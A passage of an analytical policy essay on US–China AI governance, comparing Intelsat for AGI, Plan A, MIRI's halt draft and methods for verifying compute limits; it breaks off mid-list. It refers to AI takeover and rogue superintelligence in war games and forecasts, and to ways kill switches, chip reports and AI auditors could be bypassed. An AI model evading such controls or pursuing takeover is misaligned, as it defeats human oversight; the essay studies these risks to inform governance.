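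The coalition of middle powers barely exists. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts was urging Canada and the European Union to outline a "Middle Power Charter" on technology and other matters. The same month, in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million in grants for research on how such countries could build and use leverage.

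Forethought admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that missing out could leave them powerless. It adds that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would still control most of what happened. This argument is reasonable for the shared budget and the 52%, which require few concessions from Washington, but less convincing for the shutdown switches and the allied veto on deployment. Believing that AGI was close would make allies more desperate, but it would also make Washington value sole control more highly.

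### Lead first, negotiate later

Another way to keep the United States in front is to extend its lead now and bargain afterwards. This is the strategy of Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which describes two futures. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models and promotes American AI abroad. In 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington does none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries then feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

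Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety in the meantime. But it thinks the talks will achieve the most when the United States has a large advantage, and it treats a lead as a precondition for good terms with authoritarian states. This argument is plausible but limited. If Chinese laboratories expect to reach the frontier in three months whatever happens, China has little reason to make concessions for access or accept limits. An American offer of chips or models is worth much more to China if they expect to need two years.

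A two-year lead would be hard to get. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the present lead at about eight months and think it could exceed two years. They estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months and that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would add "several" more. With distillation stopped, the lead would be about 15 months, so the chip controls and all other measures would have to add at least nine. Starting from the three-month lead that public models suggested in December, they would have to add 14.

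Their case for tighter controls rests on the gap between how much AI computing power each side can produce and how much its companies have. By their estimate, the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much as China, but American companies have only about ten times as much as Chinese ones. Legal sales, smuggling, chips made for front companies and rented foreign data centres account for the difference. For example, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. November's rule on renting is aimed at this kind of use.

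Even then, the lead might not last. Fist and colleagues call it "fragile" because someone could steal the weights of the best model, and because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may fall tenfold each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in two years, if it knew the same methods. Fist and colleagues therefore want Washington to prepare for cooperation while it extends the lead, and recommend using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for AI that automates AI research.

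### Does strength make a deal more likely?

In the bargaining example from the previous section, the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race and would accept a share of about 0.61 when the cost of catastrophe, *C*, was 0.5. Suppose a longer lead raises its chance of winning to 95%. It would then insist on at least 0.73, and China would concede everything to avoid a race. So a longer lead can get the United States a larger share, as Anthropic expects.

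But the leader also has less reason to compromise. It would now accept an equal split only if *C* were at least 2.05, up from 1.2. The total the two countries save by avoiding a race hasn't changed, because it depends on the danger, not on who is ahead.

If safety work during a long lead cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 5%, the joint saving from an agreement would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. Supporters of a long lead can fairly answer that the world would then need an agreement less, but they can't also claim that the lead makes Washington more eager to sign one. Roussel and colleagues' model allows for one exception, in which a leader that is almost sure of winning and very afraid of catastrophe may slow down even without a deal.

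China would probably trust the United States less as well. It would be negotiating with a government that had spent two years trying to hold it back and whose promises would become harder to enforce as the American lead grew. That growing lead would also give Washington a reason to keep waiting. Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. If that is right, negotiations left for later would fall in the months when the lead was worth most and the United States was least willing to trade it.

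The dialogue that Berkowitz reported in September 2026 is slight evidence against waiting, since the two governments did not need a gap of a year or two to start talking. However, nobody can say whether a stronger United States would have gained more from it.

### Selling shares to foreigners

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests a plan that needs no treaty. Private companies would build AGI under the law of their home country, most likely the United States, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. The US government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom describes this as basically the status quo, and offers it more for comparison with other plans than out of strong conviction.

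The United States would give up very little under this plan. Washington could still regulate the companies, tax their profits and keep chips from rivals. Foreign shareholders might have little say, depending on the type of share they held. In one of Bostrom's examples, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. If founders held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread, but American security reviews already limit what foreign owners of defence companies may decide.

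A foreign government that bought shares would mainly get income, along with some influence. That might reduce resentment, and Bostrom thinks it could make rivals slightly less eager to race or to sabotage American projects, though he doesn't expect it to make them stop. China could own a fifth of an American company and still be refused the company's best models on security grounds, so it would want its own. Other governments might also prefer Intelsat for AGI, because their profits from that project would not pass through the American tax system.

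### Why would anyone else join?

Whether allies would join depends on what happens if they stay out. Forethought argues that if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, its allies would have almost no control over the technology and might end up entirely at America's mercy. A few votes and a veto they can use together are better than that, and governments have joined Pax Silica in return for less. Most of the proposed founders would also give up little by agreeing not to train frontier models, because they have few frontier developers.

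So Washington could probably attract many allies even to a body it controlled. They would have more reason to hesitate if they expected American companies to keep selling them good models even if they stayed out, or if they thought, as Caudron does, that useful AI matters more to them than the most powerful AI. A sudden loss of access like the one he describes shows allies the danger of depending on the United States, which makes a vote more attractive but an American promise less so.

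China's choice is much harder. Forethought encourages China to join but doesn't make it a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse. Even if China bought the entire 23% and won over every country in good standing, together they would have 33 votes out of 100, just short of the third they would need to block a major decision that all the founders supported. To join, China would also have to close its own frontier projects.

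China could instead stay outside the project in good standing. With about a sixth of the world's people, it would get roughly 1% of the project. In the earlier example, China could expect 0.095 from racing when *C* was 0.5, so it would prefer the 1% only if *C* were above about 1.07. Access to models and promises about sovereignty would improve the offer, but China would have to trust the United States to honour them once the project had built AGI.

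Bostrom thinks it very unlikely that the United States, China and the other main countries would all close their own projects in favour of a joint one. The Chinese government might accept American leadership if it were very afraid of losing control of AI, but it would not if it mainly feared the United States. For now, Intelsat for AGI is therefore better understood as a way to organise an American alliance that leaves a place open for China than as a way to end the race.

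### Would the safeguards hold in a crisis?

Allies would need their protection most when the project was close to achieving AGI. At that point, a confrontation with China could begin, and an American president could order troops into the data centres on American soil.

The other founders could press their switches, but engineers who knew of the seizure in advance could disconnect a simple switch. Bostrom proposes a better design, in which the data centres run only while they keep receiving signed messages from other countries. If eight allies held keys and the machines needed at least three messages, any six allies could shut them down by withholding their messages. Cutting the connection would also shut them down. No ally could do this alone, which matters to Washington because a single hacked or angry government could otherwise stop the whole project. Whoever controls the data centres could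 still eventually replace the equipment in them.

Allies might also be afraid to use the switch. Shutting down the project during a confrontation with China would defy the country that protects them and remove their own best AI along with America's. The switch works much better against an open seizure than a gradual one. A president who declared an emergency and put one model to military use for 30 days would be breaking the rules, but few governments would destroy a trillion-dollar project over it.

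Dividing the weights has a sounder mathematical basis. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the key to the weights would be hidden in a curve that takes six points to determine, and each founder would hold one point. Any six founders could combine their points to recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

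This protects a model in storage, but the project has to decrypt the model to run it, and a government that controls the data centre might then be able to copy it. The United States could also retrain a model it could not copy. The engineers would probably be working for an American company, and the Defense Production Act already lets Washington compel companies to disclose what they can do and put government orders first. If half of the project's computing power was in the United States and still worked, a model that had taken three months to train would take six to retrain. The safeguards would give the allies time, perhaps enough to negotiate, but not a permanent veto.

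Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, concedes in a footnote that Washington plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the shared switches. It offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States seized the project, its allies could destroy their half of the chips, but Washington would still have the other half.

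## Could Washington accept a plan that ends its lead?

Intelsat for AGI would leave the United States with 52% of the shares. Under two other detailed proposals, the country would give up its lead in return for a lower risk of losing control of AI. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American research non-profit, published a scenario called "Plan A", in which the United States and China slow down together while other countries catch up. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, drafted an agreement to halt frontier AI development.

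### A deal in 2029 and a pause in 2035

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends Plan A but does not predict it. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without a deal and in 2040 with one. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the work should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out the timetable. After an election dominated by AI, a new American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. Both countries declare their chips, let in each other's inspectors and stop all new training, though existing models keep running. Most other countries join within the year. Training resumes in 2030 under shared rules, and AI improves until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field. Developers then pause and use these expert systems, under close guard,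 to work out how to make stronger AI reliably do what people intend. They resume careful progress towards superintelligence in 2040, or later if they have not solved this problem.

From 2030 on, developers publish almost everything about how they build their models, including their training methods and what their research data centres are doing. They keep model weights secret and customers' conversations private. Because American methods are public and the same limit on ability applies to everyone, dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier. Foreign auditors can inspect the data centres that hold nearly all AI chips.

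The most unusual part of Plan A is *mutually assured compute destruction*, a safeguard that would let each side destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. Plan A includes it because a slowdown that lets countries keep building data centres makes a later race more dangerous. A country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, because it would have far more chips. One method, similar to the switch Bostrom proposed, is to use chips that run only while they receive codes from the rival country. Another is to build the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Each country could then seize the other's sites without attacking its home territory, and the owner would presumably destroy its chips before giving them up.

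### Why would an American president agree?

*Plan A* assumes a wise American president. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team assumed the United States would make good decisions and held only other countries to realistic behaviour. The scenario is therefore not evidence that Washington would agree, but it does describe a motive for agreeing. After several frightening incidents, American officials want to slow down, but their analysts warn that China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. A joint agreement removes that objection because China would have to slow down too.

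Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gives a fuller answer in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His three reasons for accepting such a plan are loss of control, the risk of dictatorship at home and the risk of war. He thinks the people hardest to persuade are the president and the heads of AI companies, who might hope to command a superintelligence themselves. He argues that even they can't be sure of beating one another, so they should prefer a deal that gives everyone most of what they want. Soldiers, company employees and ordinary citizens have no such hope. This is a plausible account of who might support Plan A, but the president would still have to propose it.

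Kokotajlo thinks the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal. He expects Americans to take loss of control more seriously than the Chinese do, but also to feel that things are going well because they are ahead. He hopes governments can change their minds quickly. The Trump administration, for example, had condemned AI regulation and then stopped the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. In the roughly 100 war games his team has run, the United States and China often agreed on a drastic shutdown, though not in most games and usually after a superintelligent AI had already gone rogue. People who volunteer for a war game about superintelligence may also be easier to alarm than real cabinet members.

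Plan A includes some compensation for the United States. Its permit fees on compute and robots would pay every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries would get an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in the same years, which Plan A calls "a concession to political reality". Those payments require the economy to grow by about 50% in 2032, compared with the usual 3% or so in the United States. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth. A president therefore could not safely promise voters the money.

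### How much of the lead would go?

"We're not giving up our compute lead," Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours. He says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, the methods for building AI, which he calls a serious concession to China. But the scenario would shrink the compute lead too. The United States now has about seven times as much compute as China. In the scenario it would have less than twice as much, with 35% of the world's compute and robots, compared with 20% for China and 45% for everyone else.

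In the earlier bargaining example, the United States had an 80% chance of winning a race that carried a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the benefits of AI follow the shares of compute, Plan A gives the United States 0.35. At those odds, it would accept only if the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, were at least 2.2, compared with 1.2 for an equal split with China alone. Kokotajlo, however, thinks that a race would more likely than not end in loss of control. If the risk is 50%, the United States should accept 0.35 once *C* passes 0.1. He also sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A itself, which raises that threshold to about 0.3. American acceptance therefore depends much more on how dangerous officials think a race would be than on the exact share the United States is offered.

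The concession on algorithms is also the hardest to reverse. Under the plan, a collapse of the deal is meant to return both countries roughly to where they were in 2029. Destroying the new data centres would do that for compute, and would restore the old American advantage in chips. But China would keep every method that American companies had published in the meantime. Kokotajlo himself says that nobody can really "uninvent" algorithms, and gives this as a reason to steer progress towards more compute instead of better methods.

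How much the United States would lose by publication depends on how well it keeps secrets now. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies and already gets their methods. If he is right, publication would give China little it doesn't already have and would let the United States see Chinese research in return. American officials who believe that better security could stop the leaks will value secrecy more.

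### Halting instead of slowing

MIRI's draft leaves less room for bargaining over shares, because it stops the growth of AI's abilities everywhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

- above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model;
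- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and must accept monitoring;
- below 10²², they need neither.

The upper limit on training compute is a thousandth of the limit in the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training it again would be illegal. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

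Limits on training runs alone would not be enough, because methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. A single invention can also cut the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven.

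The draft therefore bans research that advances general AI towards superintelligence, along with research that would make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. The halt might last decades, until researchers have a long record of solving the problems of controlling AI.

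Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", gives up useful abilities, could leak sensitive information to inspectors and would hurt industry and financial markets. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies accepting these drawbacks. They also argue that the United States can't get the same safety alone, since China would catch up within about six months of an American pause.

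The halt would protect the American lead better than Plan A in one respect, because American companies could keep running their existing models and no Chinese company could legally train a new one to match them. But the United States would lose the chance to use its chips to extend that lead. Officials would consider this a heavy loss if they expect those chips to decide the race, but a much smaller one if they expect China to catch up anyway.

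This table compares the two proposals by the five freedoms that an agreement can limit.

| Freedom | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | a shared ceiling rises until 2035, then a pause | training above 10²⁴ operations stops, as does much research |
| Size of lead | China gets American methods; the compute lead shrinks | the gap between existing models stays, but cannot grow |
| Secrecy | research becomes public and auditors enter data centres | governments monitor chips and question researchers |
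| Military use | no secret military model above the shared ceiling | no new military model above the training limit |
| Foreign vote | no formal vote, but China can destroy new American data centres | China helps to run the agreement through a joint council |

Neither proposal resembles anything the Trump administration has accepted. Plan A does not need that administration's consent, since its deal comes in 2029, but the next administration would have to give up all five freedoms to some degree.

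### What attracts Beijing repels Washington

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger doesn't settle who gains from avoiding it. Plan A offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier, which he thinks are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the plan dropped them and kept a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspections can't help, because they show only whether a country is keeping its promises, and here one country dislikes the promises themselves.

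Others have reached the same conclusion by considering what China would accept. One commentator discussed in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) thinks China might accept equality with the United States but never a text that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz believes that if this is right, there is probably no agreement both countries would sign, because even a wise and cooperative American government could not offer equality without getting a lot in return.

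Kokotajlo says the terms are negotiable. An American who finds Plan A too generous can ask for a larger share of compute or for something unrelated to AI, and his team has no strong opinion about the final terms. He also thinks China's position could weaken. Chinese leaders probably believe now that waiting helps them, so they have little reason to sign. If they come to see that American chips will keep the United States ahead, they may welcome what *Introducing Plan A* calls an "enforced tie".

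That reply works better for China than for the United States, because the news that would make Beijing willing to negotiate would also make Washington more confident of its lead, and so unlikely to offer equal terms. The two could still agree if both became more afraid of AI itself, because a deal that left the United States with more than half of the benefits might then suit them both, as in the bargaining example. Friedman's objection is therefore stronger against Plan A's particular terms than against the general idea of a slowdown.

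Friedman doubts that leaders would react to the danger as the authors expect. Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international body that exposed their research and limited their armed forces. American officials could reason the same way. Both Plan A and MIRI's draft rely on leaders becoming much more alarmed than they are now. Scher and colleagues say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but believe that the political will would appear if leaders understood the risk. They may be right about some leaders, but a president can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still expect American companies to manage the risk better than a treaty would.

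### Who settles a dispute?

Plan A describes in great detail how to destroy data centres but offers almost no procedure for settling the disputes that could lead to that. Kokotajlo gives 80,000 Hours the example of a Chinese company that begins work on AI that learns continuously on the job. This might make the AI much more capable and existing safety methods ineffective. The research is public, so the United States notices and asks the Chinese regulator to stop it, but the regulator refuses. Washington can then complain, threaten tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy China's new data centres and expect to lose its own.

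Critics object that countries sign agreements to avoid this kind of confrontation. The World Trade Organization has panels to rule on trade disputes so its members don't have to settle each one by threats. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would disagree about whether a training method was dangerous. A government might even use the threat for another purpose. If China's economy came to depend less on AI than America's did, Beijing could gain from a crisis in which both lost their chips.

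*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) says that the world has no central planner and that the plan had to work within that constraint. Under the plan, American and Chinese regulators would agree to ban the most dangerous research, and anyone could examine the evidence behind a ban. Kokotajlo has asked critics for a better structure, and maintains that open bargaining is still safer than a secret race. He wants destruction to be so costly that nobody would resort to it over a trade quarrel.

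Open research would help governments agree on the facts, but it can't settle how much risk they should accept. High costs wouldn't always prevent a breach, either. Kokotajlo describes a future president who believes that American companies have made superintelligence safe and tells them to go ahead. Other governments are not convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so they do nothing. Kokotajlo considers this better than the present race because it would come after years of slower and more open work. An American negotiator might welcome this way out of the agreement, but a Chinese negotiator would see it as a reason not to sign.

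The lack of a formal procedure could appeal to Washington because each country would regulate its own companies and no foreign majority could outvote the United States. But Washington would have to grant China the ability to destroy American data centres, a stronger check than a vote, without knowing what might provoke China to use it. Under MIRI's more conventional draft, an executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could admit other powerful states later. The council would give Beijing a regular say over what American companies may train.

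### The authors' own odds

The authors of Plan A do not expect governments to adopt it. Five of the six estimated the chance of each main American strategy, and Eli Lifland, one of the five, also estimated how often each would avoid a takeover by AI that people could not control. Hamamoto reports both sets of figures:

| Strategy | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
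| Plan A | 3–15% | 72% |
| Sabotage China's AI and spend the extra time on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| Slow American companies by law, without a deal | 8–25% | 45% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

All five considered the race most likely. 80,000 Hours gives a 5 to 20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", which should be more likely than Plan A alone because it covers more outcomes.

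An agreement might not last, either. Friedman reports that the team sees a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years. A comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently from a team member, gives a similar figure of "more like 50%" by 2040. If the risk were the same every year, 48% over ten years would mean about 6% a year. Combined with the odds of adoption, the 48% estimate leaves a roughly 2 to 8% chance that governments adopt Plan A and it lasts a decade without serious damage.

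These figures are useful because they show that people who spent much of a year designing a deal, and who badly want one, think it probably won't happen. But the figures are weak measurements. The five forecasters work closely together and share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers would be. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in his precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is better than sabotage or a race. The team's published record is mostly about technology. When the team graded its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, it found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, which is little evidence of how well the team predicts diplomacy.

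The odds of adoption also depend on more than American willingness. Washington might refuse, Beijing might refuse, or superintelligence might arrive before the two reach an agreement. A 10% estimate could therefore mean that the United States is very reluctant, or that it is fairly willing but the other obstacles are large.

Plan A can be worth pursuing even if its odds are low. By Lifland's estimates, replacing a race with Plan A raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by 47 percentage points. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely, at the expense of a race, would cut the risk of a takeover by almost half a percentage point. That would be an enormous benefit if the estimates are even roughly right. But this calculation would not help a president decide whether to sign, because the president would want to know whether the deal would hold and what the country would have left if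 it failed.

### Starting with small, reversible steps

Friedman would treat Plan A as a distant possible end point and begin with narrow promises that either country could withdraw. These include notifying each other of incidents, crisis hotlines, human control over nuclear weapons, joint tests for a few catastrophic abilities, limited access to declared civilian data centres and some relief from export controls in return for good behaviour. The agreement would set notice periods for leaving and let a third party settle disputes. The United States and China have already accepted the hotline and the nuclear pledge in principle. Joint tests and access to data centres would be harder to accept because they would reveal something about what each country can do.

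Washington could let Chinese companies rent a fixed amount of compute for a year in a monitored data centre. In return, China would admit inspectors to one civilian site and run agreed tests of whether its new models could help someone make a biological weapon. If China broke its word, the United States could end the rental at once, whereas it could not recall chips it had sold or methods its companies had published. Concessions that expire automatically suit a leading country that fears being overtaken, because each one gives away little and the next depends on how the last one went.

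Those proposing the larger plans accept much of this. Scher and colleagues describe a route to their halt that begins with measures to build confidence and openness. *Additional research for Plan A* invites work on plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. Kokotajlo now wishes his scenario had begun with American regulation and turned to China afterwards. He told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the leading companies should devote about 10% of their compute to AI research, down from about half, and use the rest for customers and safety work.

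That proposal needs no foreign consent, and Congress could reverse it. Whether the United States would lose its lead under it depends on how much China relies on American progress. If American companies had a three-month lead and halved their pace, Chinese companies would catch up in six months at full speed. They would need a year if they slowed by a quarter because they had less to copy, and they wouldn't catch up if their pace also halved. Kokotajlo expects China to gain only a little because so many of its methods come from American companies, but nobody has tested this.

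Small steps such as a hotline and a shared test would do little to slow a race in the meantime, because every company could still train the largest model it can afford. Scher and colleagues warn that delay also makes a later halt harder, because chips spread and governments may build secret data centres. Small steps could still shorten the preparations for a larger deal. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to develop, and Washington could pay for that work now without making any commitments.

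The main difficulty is time. Kokotajlo told the senators that he saw about an even chance of AI automating all of AI research by the end of 2028. If the two governments began exchanging one-year concessions at the start of 2027, they would have completed only two rounds by then.

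## Do inspections and possible cheating cost the leader more than its rivals?

Any agreement that limits AI development needs a way to catch cheats, but both inspections and cheating may hurt the leading country more than its rivals. Its laboratories hold more secrets that a rival would want, so foreign inspections put more at risk. It could also lose its lead if a rival attempts a *breakout*, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development to gain an advantage. Stricter inspections make a breakout harder but expose more secrets, so Washington can't solve the problem just by demanding the strictest ones.

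### Too little access or too much

Countries could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a country could remove that fear by letting the other side inspect anything it liked. But inspectors see other things too, and a visit to check a base for banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

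A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to fail that it isn't worth trying, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement. If satellites and spies can provide enough transparency, countries don't need inspections. If only inspections can provide it, and they would reveal too much, there is no deal even though both sides would gain from one. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat.

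Iraq is their clearest example of the problem. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

The United States has also been reluctant to admit inspectors. In the early 1980s it proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

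The conflict between the two requirements is worst when inspectors checking what the agreement limits could also see other secrets. An AI laboratory keeps its model weights, training methods, customers' data and sometimes government work on the same computers. During the Cold War the United States was the more open society, so it usually favoured inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. In AI the positions are partly reversed, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models and American companies mostly keep theirs secret. Inspectors would probably learn more about technology in San Francisco than in Beijing, though the Chinese government may have more political secrets to protect.

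Vaynman and Volpe (2023) are pessimistic about AI for a related reason. *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 military technologies and finds that arms control almost always failed for technologies that look the same in civilian and military use and are widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. They put AI in this "dead zone". To tell whether an AI system had a military purpose, inspectors would have to study its inner workings, which could reveal a lot about other weapons and products.

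This is a strong argument against banning only military AI. It is weaker against a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, the great powers could similarly have restrained mechanised armies by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Such a ban would have been very damaging. A limit on all frontier AI would also hurt business, probably American business most, since American companies earn far more from AI than Chinese ones do.

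### What each method would reveal

| Method | What China could learn about American AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | where the chips are and how many | small hidden sites |
| Data centre audits | how companies use their chips, and perhaps their code | few methods both protect secrets and resist cheating |
| Resident inspectors | research methods, plans and security measures | inspectors remember what they see |
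| Hardware safeguards | little about models, more about how chips are made | years of development and testing |

Of the possible inspections, counting chips would reveal the least about how American AI works. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. A saboteur could use the list of declared sites, though large data centres are already visible from space. New chips might instead report their own rough location, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

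Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect governments to be able to track new chips because so few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming a company, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

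Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the training limit in the MIRI draft in a little over a day, but would need about three years to reach the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. Counting chips is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a ceiling on the very largest training runs but a poor way to enforce a near-total halt.

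Auditors also have to check what the declared chips are doing. They could rerun part of a training run on a separate computer and compare the results, but that computer would need the company's code and data, and both countries would have to trust that it wouldn't leak them. Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside, fast enough to answer users' questions but too slow for the group to join a large training run. Inspectors could check these links by examining the cables, without seeing the company's code.

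*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check that could back one another up. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could begin the last three with little preparation, but a determined state could probably evade the technical checks until engineers have done much more work on them. This is awkward for the United States, because only the technical checks could confirm compliance without showing American models to a rival.

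Aarne and Petrie propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to enforce the rules or report violations. The United States and China would both have to trust its design. China would have reason to worry about hidden flaws, given old suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. One answer is to give each device two processors, one from each side, and have the device shut down if their results differ. Inspectors would also watch the factories and test random samples. If 1,000 devices were fake, testing one device in every 1,000 would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of the fakes. This scheme might protect American models well, but it would bring Chinese inspectors into the chip supply chain, where the American lead is widest.

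None of these methods works well for research that needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers came up with about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100s provide. Governments would have to watch researchers instead. Scher's 28 options include full-time auditors like those the United States has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Another option is an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only violations, so that no foreign inspector sees the rest. Someone would still have to check that the system read all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

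### Would human inspectors be enough?

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, think governments don't need to wait for better technology. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", under which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories and data centres. The inspectors could question staff and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. AI agents would help them search the records.

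Inspectors with this much access could enforce detailed rules. To stop AI systems from designing their successors, for example, they could examine the jobs that use the most compute and limit how long agents work unsupervised. They could also check what skills a company teaches a model after its initial training, and allow medicine but not hacking. Audits of the main chip suppliers would help them find undeclared laboratories.

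Choussat and Khoja accept that the inspectors would learn trade secrets. Like Kokotajlo, they think this would change little, because foreign governments can already get the same methods by bribing staff or hacking computers.

They are probably right that inspection on this scale would make cheating at a declared laboratory very difficult. Their argument that it would do the United States little harm is less convincing. An inspector could legally read all of the laboratory's material on the day it was written, while a spy gets only part of it, often late, and may get caught.

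They compare their inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. But reading a laboratory's training code, unlike counting warheads, might teach a visitor how to build a better model. Chinese inspectors would also learn how an American laboratory protected its networks, which would help China sabotage the laboratory if the agreement collapsed. The United States would learn the same things about Chinese laboratories, but would gain less if its own methods were better.

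Inspectors from a third country or an international body might reduce these drawbacks by reporting only whether each side had complied. But both governments would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and included no spies, and the Iraqi case gives Beijing a reason to doubt this. Washington could also move military work into separate buildings closed to inspectors, but Beijing would then suspect that the forbidden work was going on there.

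### How long would there be to react?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long each country would have to answer a breakout during a pause. The argument goes as follows:

1. The follower starts six months behind. It advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, and copying provides 81% of its progress at first.
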